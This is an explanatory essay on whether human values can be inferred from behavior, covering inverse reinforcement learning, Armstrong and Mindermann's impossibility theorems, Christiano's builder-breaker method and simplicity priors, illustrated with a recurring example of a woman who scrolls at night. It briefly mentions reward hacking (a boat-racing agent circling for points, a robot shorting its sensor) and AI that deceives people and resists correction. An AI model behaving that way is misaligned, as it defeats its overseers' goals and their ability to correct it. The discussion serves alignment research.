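# Can Human Values Be Learned from Behavior in the Worst Case?

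## What would it take to learn anyone's values from what they do?

Value learning aims to build AI systems that find out what people want and then act on it. The older approach is for a programmer to write the goal down in advance, but written goals often fail to capture what the programmer meant. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) mentions CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which a learning program never finished the course because a bug let it run up a high score by crashing round in circles. The same mismatch would do far more harm in a system that planned a city or helped to run a company.

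People's behavior shows much of what they want, so researchers have tried to infer goals from behavior, an approach called inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a program to earn a numerical reward, while the inverse problem is to find a reward that would explain the behavior. But people also make mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved that no amount of behavior alone is enough to distinguish what people want from their mistakes. That leaves open whether any method could learn the values of every possible human, or only of people whose kinds of mistakes someone has described to it beforehand.

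### Why copying is not enough

Suppose a woman called Ruth scrolls on her phone in bed until one o'clock every night, and every morning says she wishes she had slept. An AI could learn to predict Ruth perfectly, but that would only let it copy what she does. To do better than Ruth on her behalf, it has to know which parts of her behavior to keep and which to correct. Here, that means knowing whether she wants to be on her phone, or wants to sleep and fails to.

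Armstrong and Mindermann give further reasons for learning a goal instead of a habit. A goal carries over to new surroundings, and it is usually much shorter to describe than the behavior it produces. "Ruth wants eight hours of sleep" fits in a line and still applies in a hotel six time zones away, where a record of her habits at home would help little.

Most methods for finding the goal assume that people act optimally, or optimally with random slips. In a common version, noisy rationality, the chance that a person picks an action is proportional to the exponential of its value to them. With two options, the one she values more gets at least an even chance. If Ruth valued sleep more, the probability of her scrolling 300 nights in a row would be at most one in 2 to the power 300, so under this assumption it is almost certain that she prefers the phone. The assumption effectively rules out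 a person who makes the same mistake every night. Yet human errors often repeat in this way, as Armstrong and Mindermann point out, and repeated errors distort the inference.

### Policies, planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann start with a formal model of the world, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state. A state is a situation, such as "in bed at eleven, phone within reach", and it can include everything that has happened so far.

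A *policy*, written π, is a full description of what a person would do in every situation, including what they would say. A *reward function*, R, gives a number between −1 and 1 to each state and action, and stands for how much the person values taking that action there. It is the formal stand-in for "values". Between the two sits the *planner*, p, the function that turns a person's reward function into their policy. All their rationality goes into the planner, and so do all their mistakes. In symbols:

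p(R) = π

The AI observes a policy π and tries to infer the reward function R behind it. Any planner and reward function that together produce π form a *planner-reward pair*, or a decomposition of π.

A simplified version of Ruth's life has two situations and two possible actions in each. The table shows her policy and two candidate reward functions.

| Situation | Action | Does Ruth do it? | R_phone | R_sleep |
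|---|---|---|---|---|
| In bed | Scroll | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| In bed | Sleep | No | 0 | 1 |
| Morning | Say "I wish I had slept" | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Morning | Say "I had a nice evening" | No | 0 | 0 |

Two planners can produce π from different rewards. The first, p_best, always picks the action with the highest reward. The second, p_weak, does the same except in bed with a phone, where it picks the action with the lowest. Then p_best(R_phone) = π and p_weak(R_sleep) = π. Under the first explanation, Ruth enjoys her evenings on the phone and says at breakfast that she wants sleep because she likes to sound responsible. Under the second, she does want sleep, as she says in the morning, but has no self-control at eleven at night.

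Ruth's morning remark doesn't break the tie, because it is itself an action and has its own rows in the table. Asking her more questions adds more rows, and interpreting each answer requires an account of whether she was sincere, polite, or self-deceived. That account is part of the planner. Her words may still be excellent evidence of her values, but only to someone who already assumes something about when she means what she says.

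*Regret* measures what a wrong guess costs. It is the value lost, by the person's true reward function, compared with the best that anyone could have done:

Reg(π′, R)(s) = V*_R(s) − V^π′_R(s)

Here π′ is the policy the AI follows, s is the starting state, V*_R is the highest expected total reward from that state, and V^π′_R is the expected total reward under the AI's policy. If the AI settles on R_phone and keeps the feed interesting past midnight, while Ruth's true reward function is R_sleep, she loses 1 every night and 365 in a year. She loses the same amount if she loves her evenings on the phone and the AI locks it.

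Some ambiguities about R don't matter. For example, halving all the numbers leaves Ruth's preferences unchanged. More observation can resolve other ambiguities. If there is never a novel on the night table, we can't tell from her nights whether she would rather read than scroll, but somebody can put one there and watch. A reward function is *identifiable* when unlimited data of the kind in question determine it uniquely, up to harmless differences like the halving. It is *partially identified* when those data only narrow it to a set of candidates. Armstrong and Mindermann added to this older picture an ambiguity that comes from irrationality and can remain after every possible observation. They assume that the AI already knows the whole policy and the whole environment, so watching Ruth for longer would teach it nothing, and both accounts of her would still fit what it knows.

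### The easy goal inference problem

Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped invent the technique of training AI systems on human feedback, isolated the same difficulty another way, by assuming away the practical obstacles. In his version, you have a computer with unlimited power and a person's complete policy as a lookup table, which lists what they would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable representation of what that person wants, even an approximate one. He named this the easy goal inference problem and thought it was wide open.

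Ruth's full table would cover far more than her nights at home. It would include what she does when the battery dies or when a friend offers her fifty dollars to put the phone down, and what she says after a week of patient argument about how she lives. Even though the table would answer every question about what Ruth would do, it would still leave open what she wants.

Christiano thought the central difficulty was modeling people's mistakes. In most of machine learning a more accurate model is better, but a perfectly accurate model of a person only reproduces that person. To improve on the person, a machine needs the part of the model that marks some behavior as error, and he saw no good way to obtain it. Existing error models describe a rational agent plus noise, whereas humans are a mix of interacting processes that evolution shaped for reproduction. He suggested that the most likely principled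 answer to what the human brain is optimizing is "reproductive success", rather than the values we want to learn. He thought that listing all the ways people fall short of rationality would be no easier than writing down a complete model of human behavior. Ordinary training can't supply the error model either, because it usually scores a model by how accurately it predicts behavior, and both accounts of Ruth predict hers perfectly.

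He granted that simple error models do well in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but doubted that they would be good enough for designing a city or setting good policies. He also thought that progress in cognitive science might show that the question was never well defined, instead of answering it.

Another worry about the table is that a person might have a wish that some inner filter keeps out of everything they do and say, in every possible situation. The policy would not reflect this wish, though something in the brain might. Whether a wish hidden this completely counts as one of the person's values is debatable, but a method that uses only behavior has to leave it out, which amounts to assuming that it doesn't count.

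### Ambitious and narrow value learning

How much the problem matters depends on how much of a person's values the AI needs to learn. In *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, an essay on Arbital, Christiano described two ends of a spectrum. An AI that does *ambitious* value learning learns a person's preferences over very long-term outcomes. It could go on pursuing the person's goals if they died tomorrow, and it might choose quite different plans from theirs for the coming months and years if it judged that those would serve the goals better. An AI that does *narrow* value learning learns the smaller aims a person is pursuing now, such as getting an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone or fixing a software bug without creating another. It may correct errors, but only ones the person would recognize as errors.

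The ambitious project faces problems even before it tries to account for human mistakes. People are unsure how to weigh their own welfare against that of others, and they give inconsistent answers to simple questions about it. Christiano's hard cases include the difference between what we really want to do and what we enjoy in the moment, which is Ruth's difficulty. He thought it unlikely that a single notion of "what I want" exists in many of these cases. An ambitious learner must also extend whatever it finds to matters that few people have considered, such as population ethics or technologies that do not exist yet.

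Narrow value learning requires less. Where preferences are unclear or contradictory, its users are satisfied if the machine does at least as well as a person would. The objection is that a sufficiently capable machine can make much better long-term plans than we can, and people will eventually want to use that ability. Christiano replied that narrow learning can do more than it seems to. People plainly want to stay in control of their AI systems and to understand the world better, and an AI could use all its abilities to pursue those aims without settling what a good life is. It could also correct mistakes in a person's deliberation and let that deliberation determine the larger values. He expected good narrow value learning to make even superintelligent systems significantly simpler to control, but conceded that nobody understood the relationship between the two problems very well.

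But narrowing the task does not remove the ambiguity. Whether to dim Ruth's phone at eleven is about as narrow as a question can be, and we cannot answer it from her behavior.

### The builder and the breaker

*Worst-case value learning* requires a method to succeed for every human in a stated class, however unusual. A company selling a sleep app, by contrast, could accept a method that infers most customers' values correctly. The worst-case standard comes from Christiano's wider work on AI safety. In *My research methodology*, Christiano (2021) started from the wish to avoid egregious misalignment, his term for AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction. Most proposals for avoiding it depend on what neural networks happen to learn. He wanted algorithms that would work whatever networks learn, and for which nobody could tell a plausible story of failure.

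Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) turned this into a game in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. A builder proposes a training strategy. A breaker describes a test case, a hypothetical world in which the strategy might fail. The builder says what a good outcome would be in that world, and the breaker describes a bad outcome that the strategy could produce instead. The builder may then press for detail and look for contradictions in the breaker's story. If the story doesn't hold up, the breaker tries another; otherwise the builder needs a new strategy.

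In a round about Ruth, the builder might propose that the AI trust whatever people say the next morning. The breaker could respond with Tom, who loves his late evenings but apologizes for them out of habit, because he grew up in a house where staying up late was shameful. The AI should leave Tom's phone alone, but the builder's AI would lock it. The builder could object that nobody apologizes every morning for something he enjoys, but that is hard to defend, and the breaker needs only one such person, however rare.

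There are limits on what the breaker can invent. Christiano recounts dropping one of his own failure stories because it required an AI to simulate the physics of the world in full detail, including the computer it was running on, which is impossible. He then found a less extreme version that caused the same trouble. Christiano, Cotra and Xu also count only unambiguous failures, such as an AI reporting that a diamond is in the room while knowing that it is gone. That rule is harder to apply to values. The diamond's location is a fact, but to win with Tom the breaker has to stipulate what Tom really values, and the builder can dispute that there is any such fact beyond what Tom does and says. Much therefore depends on which humans the breaker may choose.

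Christiano and colleagues held methods to a worst-case standard because they feared that a strategy which works on AI of roughly human ability might break down soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to devise another. Christiano also thought that this harder problem might be quicker to work on. It is often easier to think of one way an algorithm could fail than to find out how it behaves in practice, and a strategy that has to work everywhere has to work in toy cases, where people can reason clearly. If every algorithm failed in the same sort of way, he hoped to generalize those failures into an explanation of why the problem cannot be solved, which he would also count as a success.

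In 2021 Christiano put the chance of finding a strategy that survives this treatment at 25–50%, based on "a soup of optimistic intuitions". The problem had come to look much more tractable to him over the previous ten years, and he thought theoretical questions often end in either a solution or a clear picture of the obstacle. But he admitted that the problem was very imprecisely stated, and he named feasibility as one of his biggest concerns. He started from the feeling that egregious misalignment was a strange failure that careful design ought to prevent. Some readers disagreed and regarded it as the default result of strong optimization, and one that nobody yet knew how to avoid.

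The estimate did not cover whether an AI could read Ruth's values. An AI could be honest with her and accept her corrections without knowing whether she should put the phone down. Christiano's more recent figures don't directly update the estimate either. In 2026 he returned to lead the Alignment Research Center, the organization behind the builder-breaker work, and gave it about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' labor obsolete. According to a November 2026 interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

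The Alignment Research Center itself has moved to more concrete problems. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a reorientation towards one goal, understanding a neural network's outputs better than one can by running it on random inputs. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by the center's researcher Michael Winer, sets out the longer plan, which is to estimate from a network's inner workings how often it would do something catastrophic, and to train it until the estimate is acceptably small. The plan also needs a well-defined function to align the network to, one that scores its outputs or their results. Winer, who speaks only for himself, calls this the most neglected part of the center's agenda. The version he finds most plausible is an AI that keeps its user safe and informed according to her present preferences and leaves the hard questions to her future self. The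 AI would have to do this without influencing what her future self concludes, which he regards as an unsolved technical problem.

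## What do the impossibility theorems prove?

Researchers knew that behavior leaves rewards uncertain well before anyone tried to account for human mistakes. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) studied how to infer the reward function of an agent that never errs, given its whole policy. They found that even then a large set of reward functions would make the same policy optimal, which they called degeneracy. Much of that uncertainty is harmless, and further observation can remove most of the rest. The theorems of Armstrong and Mindermann concern a separate uncertainty, which arises only when the agent may make mistakes.

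### When the agent never errs

The harmless part of the ambiguity is a choice of units, like halving all of Ruth's numbers. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) proved that multiplying a reward function by a positive number, or adding the same constant everywhere, leaves an optimal agent's behavior unchanged in every possible environment, and that no other change does this. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states therefore describe the same wants as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

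Amin and Singh also include in this class an agent whose reward is the same everywhere. Such an agent has no reason to prefer any action, so it may do anything, including whatever we have observed it do. No experiment can therefore rule out that an agent wants nothing. Amin and Singh did not require their algorithm to detect such agents, because in practice people study agents they believe want something. That is reasonable for a mouse in a maze, but a similar and more awkward problem arises once agents can make mistakes.

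More observation can remove a different part of the uncertainty. Ng and Russell worked out when a policy π is optimal for a reward function R:

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a

In this formula, R lists the reward for each state. The matrices P_π and P_a contain the probabilities of moving between states under the policy π and under action a. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards, and (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the expected total discounted reward from each state for an agent that follows π. The condition holds when the agent could never gain by taking some other action once and then returning to π. It is a set of linear inequalities on R, and usually many reward functions satisfy them all.

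Amin and Singh illustrate this with an agent in a walled grid that walks to square x by a shortest path from wherever it starts. The agent may value only x, or it may also value another square, y, a little and pass through it when that adds no steps. Moving the walls can show which is true. If x is now eleven steps away and y only four, and the agent goes to y, then y has some value, and we also learn something about how much. Each new environment adds inequalities and shrinks the set of candidate reward functions. An experimenter who could build any environment could recover the reward function as precisely as they liked, apart from its units, using a number of experiments that grows only logarithmically with the number of states.

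This works only if the agent acts optimally wherever we put it. Suppose a friend offers Ruth fifty dollars to put her phone down, and she takes the money and sleeps. If she always does what she values most, then she values fifty dollars more than an evening of scrolling. But she may instead want sleep and lack self-control, in which case fifty dollars was enough to give her some. We can keep the self-control explanation by adding "unless someone pays her" to the description of her planner, and we can handle the next experiment in the same way. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) similarly proves that a user with a fixed bias acts exactly like an unbiased user in a different environment.

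### Any reward fits any behavior

Since the AI already knows the whole policy and environment, the only test left for a planner-reward pair is whether it produces π. Armstrong and Mindermann call a pair that does so *compatible* with π, and their first theorem is about how little this test excludes:

Theorem 1: for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

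The proof takes one line. Let p be the planner that turns every reward function into π; then it turns R into π.

Ruth's deepest wish could be to flood her apartment or to keep the floors dry. Her behavior is compatible with both, because there is a planner that makes her scroll at night and complain in the morning whatever she wants. Her policy therefore rules out no reward function. By the second half of the theorem, any planner that yields π from at least one reward function also remains a candidate. Watching Ruth eliminates only planners that could never lead to what she does, such as one that makes everybody go to sleep at eleven whatever they want.

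Banning planners that ignore values altogether barely helps, though using them in the proof can feel like a cheat because nobody's mind works that way. Suppose a planner must respond to the rewards in every situation by taking either the highest-scoring action or the lowest. For any reward function without ties, we can define a planner that takes the highest where Ruth does what the function ranks highest, and the lowest where she does the opposite. This planner reproduces Ruth's policy. The same family includes p_weak, the planner that gives in to the phone in bed and otherwise chooses well, which looked like ordinary psychology. With more than two actions, the argument still works if the planner can also take the third best or the tenth.

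Probabilities don't help either, unless someone supplies them. To update on Ruth's behavior, an observer has to know how likely that behavior is under each reward function:

P(π | R) = Σ_p P(π | R, p) P(p)

The last factor is the prior probability of each planner, and Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the sum is undefined without it. Treating all planners as equally likely doesn't help us infer what Ruth wants. Her small world has four possible policies, and sixteen reward functions if every entry is 0 or 1. A planner assigns one of the four policies to each reward function, so there are 4¹⁶, or about 4.3 billion, planners. For each reward function, exactly a quarter of the planners produce Ruth's behavior. Her behavior therefore has probability 1/4 whether she wants her phone, sleep or nothing, and observing it should not change anyone's opinion of what she wants. Anyone who concludes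 from her behavior that Ruth probably wants to sleep must already think some planners are more likely than others.

Armstrong and Mindermann regard this as a case of David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. Ruth's policy is a fact about what is. Her reward function sets the standard by which some of her behavior counts as a mistake, and that standard does not follow from the facts about her behavior.

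### Five accounts of Ruth

Theorem 1 leaves a very large number of compatible pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann single out three "degenerate" pairs that anyone can write down from the policy alone. These pairs are also a problem for the proposal to choose the simplest explanation.

One uses the *indifferent planner*, p_π, from the one-line proof. If it is paired with a reward of zero everywhere, Ruth scrolls and complains automatically, wants nothing, and no outcome is better for her than any other. Amin and Singh could set such an agent aside by assuming that their subject wanted something and pursued it well, but an observer who knows nothing about the planner cannot make that assumption.

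Another uses the *greedy planner*, p_g, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Its partner is R_π, a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else:

p_g(R)(s) = the action a with the highest R(s, a)

R_π(s, a) = 1 if π(s) = a, and 0 otherwise

In Ruth's table, R_π is the same function as R_phone. R_phone looked like a fondness for her phone, but we can produce it mechanically by writing 1 beside each thing she does. If we extend it to the rest of her life, it implies that she wants to burn her toast whenever she burns it.

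The last of the three reverses everything. For any planner p, the *reversed planner* −p does what p would do if every reward changed sign, so −p(R) = p(−R). The reversed greedy planner takes the action with the lowest reward. If we give it −R_π, we get a Ruth who hates everything she does and does it every time. The two minus signs cancel:

−p_g(−R_π) = p_g(R_π) = π

The same trick works on any compatible pair, including a sensible one. The planner p_weak and the reward function R_sleep described a Ruth who wants sleep but gives in to her phone. In the reversed pair, she prefers scrolling to sleep and does what she prefers every night. At breakfast she wants to say that she had a nice evening, but she says the opposite.

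| Planner | Reward function | Scroll in bed (she does) | Sleep in bed | Say "I wish I had slept" (she does) | Say "I had a nice evening" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p_π | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| p_g | R_π | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| −p_g | −R_π | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| p_weak | R_sleep | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| −p_weak | −R_sleep | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Ruth behaves the same way in every row, but an AI trying to help her would act very differently depending on which row it believed. Under the zero reward, any action would be as good as any other. Under R_π, the AI could not improve on what she already does, because her regret is zero in every situation. Under −R_π, she loses a point at every step, so the AI would help her most by stopping her from doing whatever she was about to do.

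Common sense rules out some of these rows, but it doesn't always leave a single answer. Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* gives an example. A simple agent can press either of two buttons. It presses the first every turn until someone outside presses a third button, X. Then it switches to the second, and it switches back if X is pressed again. Perhaps the agent wants to press the first button, and pressing X is like coercive brain surgery. Perhaps it wants to press the second, and X frees it from tiresome social obligations. Or perhaps X changes what the agent enjoys. Each reading is a natural description of something that happens to people, and we can't choose among them even though we have the agent's complete program.

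One reader replied that we could use biology to decide, and should count X as damage if pressing it made a living creature less fit. That might be a good rule, but it adds a premise connecting fitness with values. Armstrong and Mindermann reject a similar premise elsewhere because human goals are not the same as evolution's.

### How much a wrong guess can cost

The second impossibility result, from work on faulty reward signals, gives a lower bound on worst-case regret. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) imagined a house robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reading. In their model, each state has a true reward, and a corruption function, which can differ from state to state, determines what the robot sees. They proved that if any true reward and any corruption are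 possible, every policy has a worst-case regret at least half as large as the greatest regret any policy could suffer. If the robot distrusts the shower and bakes cakes instead, it may be making a mistake, because the cake reading could be the false one and the shower could be as good as it seems.

The proof pairs every possible world with another in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes so that the robot sees the same readings in both. The robot therefore can't tell which world it is in. At every step, the true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1, so any gain in one is matched by an equal loss in the other.

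Armstrong and Mindermann applied this result to people by treating behavior as the corrupted signal. A reward function goes into the planner, as the true reward goes into the corruption function, and a possibly misleading policy comes out. Their rewards run from −1 to 1, so the mirror image of R is −R, and Theorem 1 guarantees that the person's behavior fits both. If an AI follows the policy π′, its expected total under −R is exactly minus its total under R. Adding its two regrets gives

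Reg(π′, R) + Reg(π′, −R) = V*_R + V*_−R

and π′ has dropped out. Since V*_−R is minus the lowest total that any policy gets under R, the right-hand side is the gap between the best policy for R and the worst. That gap is the most that anyone could lose under R. Two regrets that add up to the gap cannot both be less than half of it. Choosing the R with the largest gap gives the theorem:

max_R Reg(π′, R)(s) ≥ ½ · max_{π″, R} Reg(π″, R)(s)

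A single decision with three options illustrates the bound. One reward function scores action A at 1, B at −1 and C at 0, and the true reward function may be this one or its negative.

| Action | Score under R | Score under −R | Regret under R | Regret under −R | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| B | −1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The maximum regret is 2, so by the theorem the worst-case regret is at least 1. Choosing C achieves that bound, and so does tossing a fair coin between A and B. No mixture does better, because if the AI picks A with probability a and B with probability b, its two possible regrets are 1 − (a − b) and 1 + (a − b). These add up to 2, so the larger is at least 1. An AI that settles on R and maximizes it picks A and risks a regret of 2.

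*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Alexander Turner's doctoral thesis, contains a similar theorem. If the possible reward functions include enough opposites, every policy loses at least half of the attainable value in the worst case. Turner's simplest example has two states, only one of which is rewarding, and nobody knows which, so the best policy is to alternate between them. An AI could treat Ruth the same way by locking her phone every other night. She would lose 182 or 183 points a year whether she wants the phone or the sleep, instead of risking all 365.

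Regret of this size is a worst case, and the theorem does not establish how likely it is. Someone who thought there was a 90% chance that Ruth wants to sleep would lock the phone every night, with an expected regret of about 37 points a year. But a method that has to work for every human cannot rely on that probability, because the breaker in Christiano's game can choose the one woman in ten who loves her phone.

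It is debatable how much of this was new. NIPS (2018), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, published the reviews alongside it. One reviewer wrote that the planner simply takes the place of the corruption function and that the transfer could not have required much work, and advised putting more weight on the paper's other result, about simplicity. Another complained that the paper has no experiments in which people perform a task. Experiments would help show how badly human errors distort inference in practice, but they could not have changed either theorem, since both hold whatever people do.

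### What the theorems leave open

The bound applies only if any reward function could be the true one, which is why Everitt and colleagues did not find their theorem surprising. If every kind of corruption is possible, nothing connects the reward the robot observes with the true reward. They therefore specified a connection, studying robots that have some states where the signal is trustworthy and a limit on how many of the others are corrupt. The same reasoning applies to planners, because Theorem 1 covers all of them and its conclusion need not hold for a smaller set.

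If we fix a single planner, most of the ambiguity disappears. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) has a proof that the policy of a noisily rational agent, whose degree of randomness we know, determines its reward function except for two kinds of change. One moves reward around among the possible outcomes of an action without altering the average. The other, *potential shaping*, assigns each state a number Φ(s) and adds

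Φ(s) − γ · (expected Φ of the next state)

to the reward for each action. Over a lifetime these additions cancel. What the agent pays on entering a state it gets back on leaving, allowing for the discount, and the only remainder is Φ of the starting state, which no choice affects. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes an equally exact result for perfectly optimal agents, and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents the potential as the standard limit on what an expert's behavior in one environment can reveal, however rich the data. Even this ambiguity can shrink. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, showed that for noisily rational agents, sufficiently different environments leave only a constant undetermined.

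Each of these results rules out at least one of R and −R, unless the agent is indifferent. Weaker restrictions rule out less. Suppose only that Ruth acts against her values in at most one of her two situations. Leaving out ties, she has four possible patterns of preference, since she may prefer scrolling or sleeping, and complaining about her evening or praising it. The assumption rules out only the pattern in which she prefers sleeping and praising her evening.

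One reader of Armstrong's essay argued that such restrictions could achieve a lot. He described using a kitchen knife to make a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, and thought this one choice was enough to rule out the reversed reward functions. He expected more tests like it to rule out most of the dangerous ones, so he found the need for assumptions interesting but not a strong argument against inverse reinforcement learning. Armstrong answered that any particular reward function is easy to reject, but that a great many would survive, a lot of them simpler than the right one. He suspected that the reader's assumptions would look trickier once somebody wrote them out.

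The reader was right about what the theorem proves. It applies to a learner that assumes nothing about planners, and it gives no estimate of how many assumptions would be enough. But the knife test also relies on an assumption about planners. It counts against the reversed reward function only if we assume that a man who makes a sandwich instead of stabbing himself is doing what he wants.

The theorems don't limit prediction. All five accounts of Ruth predict her every move, including the one in which she wants nothing. In another essay, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong compares this with a theory in which invisible angels push every particle just as general relativity predicts. Physicists can ignore the angels because both theories make the same predictions. Rival accounts of a person's preferences also make the same predictions, but an AI that maximizes one set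 of preferences will produce a very different world from an AI that maximizes another. A reader of that essay gave two examples. We might decide that a man who drinks too much coffee is making a mistake, and that the AI should help him drink less. But we could also decide that he is making a mistake by not taking heroin, since he would act as though he wanted it if he tried it.

Finally, the theorems take the policy as the only evidence. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider what other evidence there might be, using the example of Alice, a poker player who holds a full house against Bob. Only four tens would beat her, which is unlikely, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, have concluded from his manner that he holds the tens, and hope to flatter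 him by losing a big pot. In this hand the two reward functions are exact negatives of each other, and the call fits both. Somebody who could read the program that Alice runs might be able to tell them apart. If she wants the money, the program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. If she wants to flatter Bob, it estimates that chance from his behavior and calls if it is below a half.

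But we have to know what the parts of the program stand for. A variable named "Bob's behavior" settles the question only if it actually tracks Bob's behavior, and nobody has labeled the parts of a human brain. The two-button agent is another reason for caution, since having its whole program did not help.

Another source of evidence is other people's behavior in cases where we already know what they wanted. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) accept both impossibility results and avoid them by training a model on examples of behavior paired with the correct rewards. The model learns to infer rewards directly from behavior, so nobody has to describe the planner. In simulated robot tasks it recovered the goal even from very poor demonstrations, as accurately as the demonstrations allowed. The method relies on new behavior coming from the same mix of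 people and habits as the training examples, and on someone knowing the correct rewards for those examples. In a robot task the experimenter knows them because the experimenter sets the goal. To use the method for Ruth, somebody would first have to decide what many people who scroll until one in the morning really want.

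## Does choosing the simplest explanation find the right values?

Ruth's behavior fits every reward function, so it can favor one over another only if we first assume that some planners are more likely than others. A natural way to choose those assumptions is Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. It seems to help with Ruth, because "she wants sleep but has no self-control at night" is short, while a planner that turns a wish for a flooded apartment into exactly how she spends her evenings sounds long and contrived.

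Occam's razor has overcome similar results before. In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved the original no-free-lunch theorems, which show that no optimization method beats any other on average over every possible problem. The same difficulty arises in prediction. Suppose a lamp has come on every other evening for ten evenings. The next ten evenings could go in 1,024 ways, all compatible with the record, so an observer who considers every sequence equally likely learns nothing about them from the first ten. An observer who gives more credence to sequences with short descriptions will expect the lamp to keep alternating. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, a version of their paper under another title, explain that this usually works because the processes that produce real data have structure and limited complexity,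 which makes some data sets much more likely than others.

They argue that Occam's razor is not enough to learn human values from behavior. They prove part of the argument and conjecture the rest, and the conjecture drew a detailed reply.

### How to measure simplicity

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. A million alternating zeros and ones need only a short program with a loop. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly need a program about a million bits long, because the tosses have no pattern. A *simplicity prior* gives each hypothesis h a credence proportional to 2^−K(h), so every extra bit halves the credence. A hypothesis whose shortest program is 20 bits longer than its rival's starts out about a million times less credible.

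In value learning, the hypotheses are planner-reward pairs, and K(p, R) is the length of the shortest program that outputs both the planner p and the reward R. No algorithm can calculate K in general, but we can still ask whether the simplest pair would be the right one if we knew it.

Length also depends on the programming language. Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, notes that switching languages changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever the object. But that number can be large. For example, a language could use the letter Q to mean "wants sleep, gives in to her phone", which would make the sensible account of Ruth about as simple as anything can be in that language.

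Armstrong and Mindermann accept that such tailored languages exist, but exclude them by requiring a language to be *c-reasonable*, meaning that a few elementary operations each add at most c bits to a program. These operations are building the degenerate pairs from a policy, applying a planner to a reward function, and negating both halves of a pair. Each takes only a line or two of their pseudocode, so in an ordinary language c should be tiny compared with the length of a program that reproduces everything a person would do in every situation.

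### The two proofs

Proposition 7 is about the degenerate pairs: the planner that ignores its reward, the greedy planner whose reward is for doing whatever the person does, and the reversal of the greedy pair. Each can be written as a short wrapper around a program for Ruth's policy:

K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(π) + c

Any other compatible pair must also contain enough to reproduce her policy, because applying its planner to its reward function gives π:

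K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + c

Together, the two lines show that a degenerate pair is at most 2c bits longer than any compatible pair, including the simplest. Occam's razor therefore cannot rank the degenerate pairs far below the simplest pair.

Proposition 8 states that a pair and its reversal differ in complexity by at most c:

|K(−p, −R) − K(p, R)| ≤ c

To reverse the account, we swap "highest" and "lowest" in the description of p_weak, which leaves it the same length, and put a minus sign in front of R_sleep. Ruth's behavior fits the original account and its reversal equally well, and the simplicity prior can favor one over the other by odds of at most 2^c to one.

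A NIPS reviewer complained that the paper put no upper bound on the constant, and that a large constant would make the results much weaker. This is a fair criticism of the formal statements, though the operations are simple. A bigger limitation is that Proposition 7 only places the degenerate pairs near the minimum, which leaves open whether the account people would endorse is at the minimum.

### The unproved step

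Conjecture 9 fills that gap. It holds that the pair people would endorse is much more complex than the simplest compatible pair. We can see the idea by measuring, for each situation, how much reward a person forgoes by doing what they do:

B(s) = R(s, π(s)) − max_a R(s, a)

This *bias function* is zero where the person takes the action with the highest immediate reward and negative where they don't. For the five accounts of Ruth it gives:

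| Account | In bed | Morning |
|---|---|---|
| Wants nothing (p_π, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Wants whatever she does (p_g, R_π) | 0 | 0 |
| Hates whatever she does (−p_g, −R_π) | −1 | −1 |
| Wants sleep, gives in (p_weak, R_sleep) | −1 | 0 |
| The reversal of that (−p_weak, −R_sleep) | 0 | −1 |

The bias function has the same value everywhere for the degenerate pairs, but it varies for the sensible pair. Over a whole life, it would be a long, irregular record of when Ruth goes wrong and how badly. The sensible pair is enough to calculate both her policy and this record. If the record is hard to work out from the policy alone, the pair's description must be longer than the policy's by roughly the amount of extra detail in the record.

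Armstrong and Mindermann gave three reasons for thinking that human values are hard to work out from behavior. One is that human biases are very detailed. In the anchoring bias, for example, people's estimates shift towards a number they have just heard. If hearing a random number raises the price a man will pay for chocolate, we call that a mistake, but if a better taste raises the price, we call that a preference. The price depends on the situation in both cases, so a program has to record separately which kind of dependence counts as an error.

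Armstrong's *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information* counts the extra bits in a small example. A man bids for chocolate in an auction designed to reward honest bids. He would pay €40 for the kind he likes and €30 for the other. Before each sale, the auctioneer mentions 60 or 0 at random and calls milk chocolate sweet or dark chocolate sour. After hearing 60, the man bids €50 for milk and €40 for dark. After hearing 0, he bids €30 for milk and €20 for dark.

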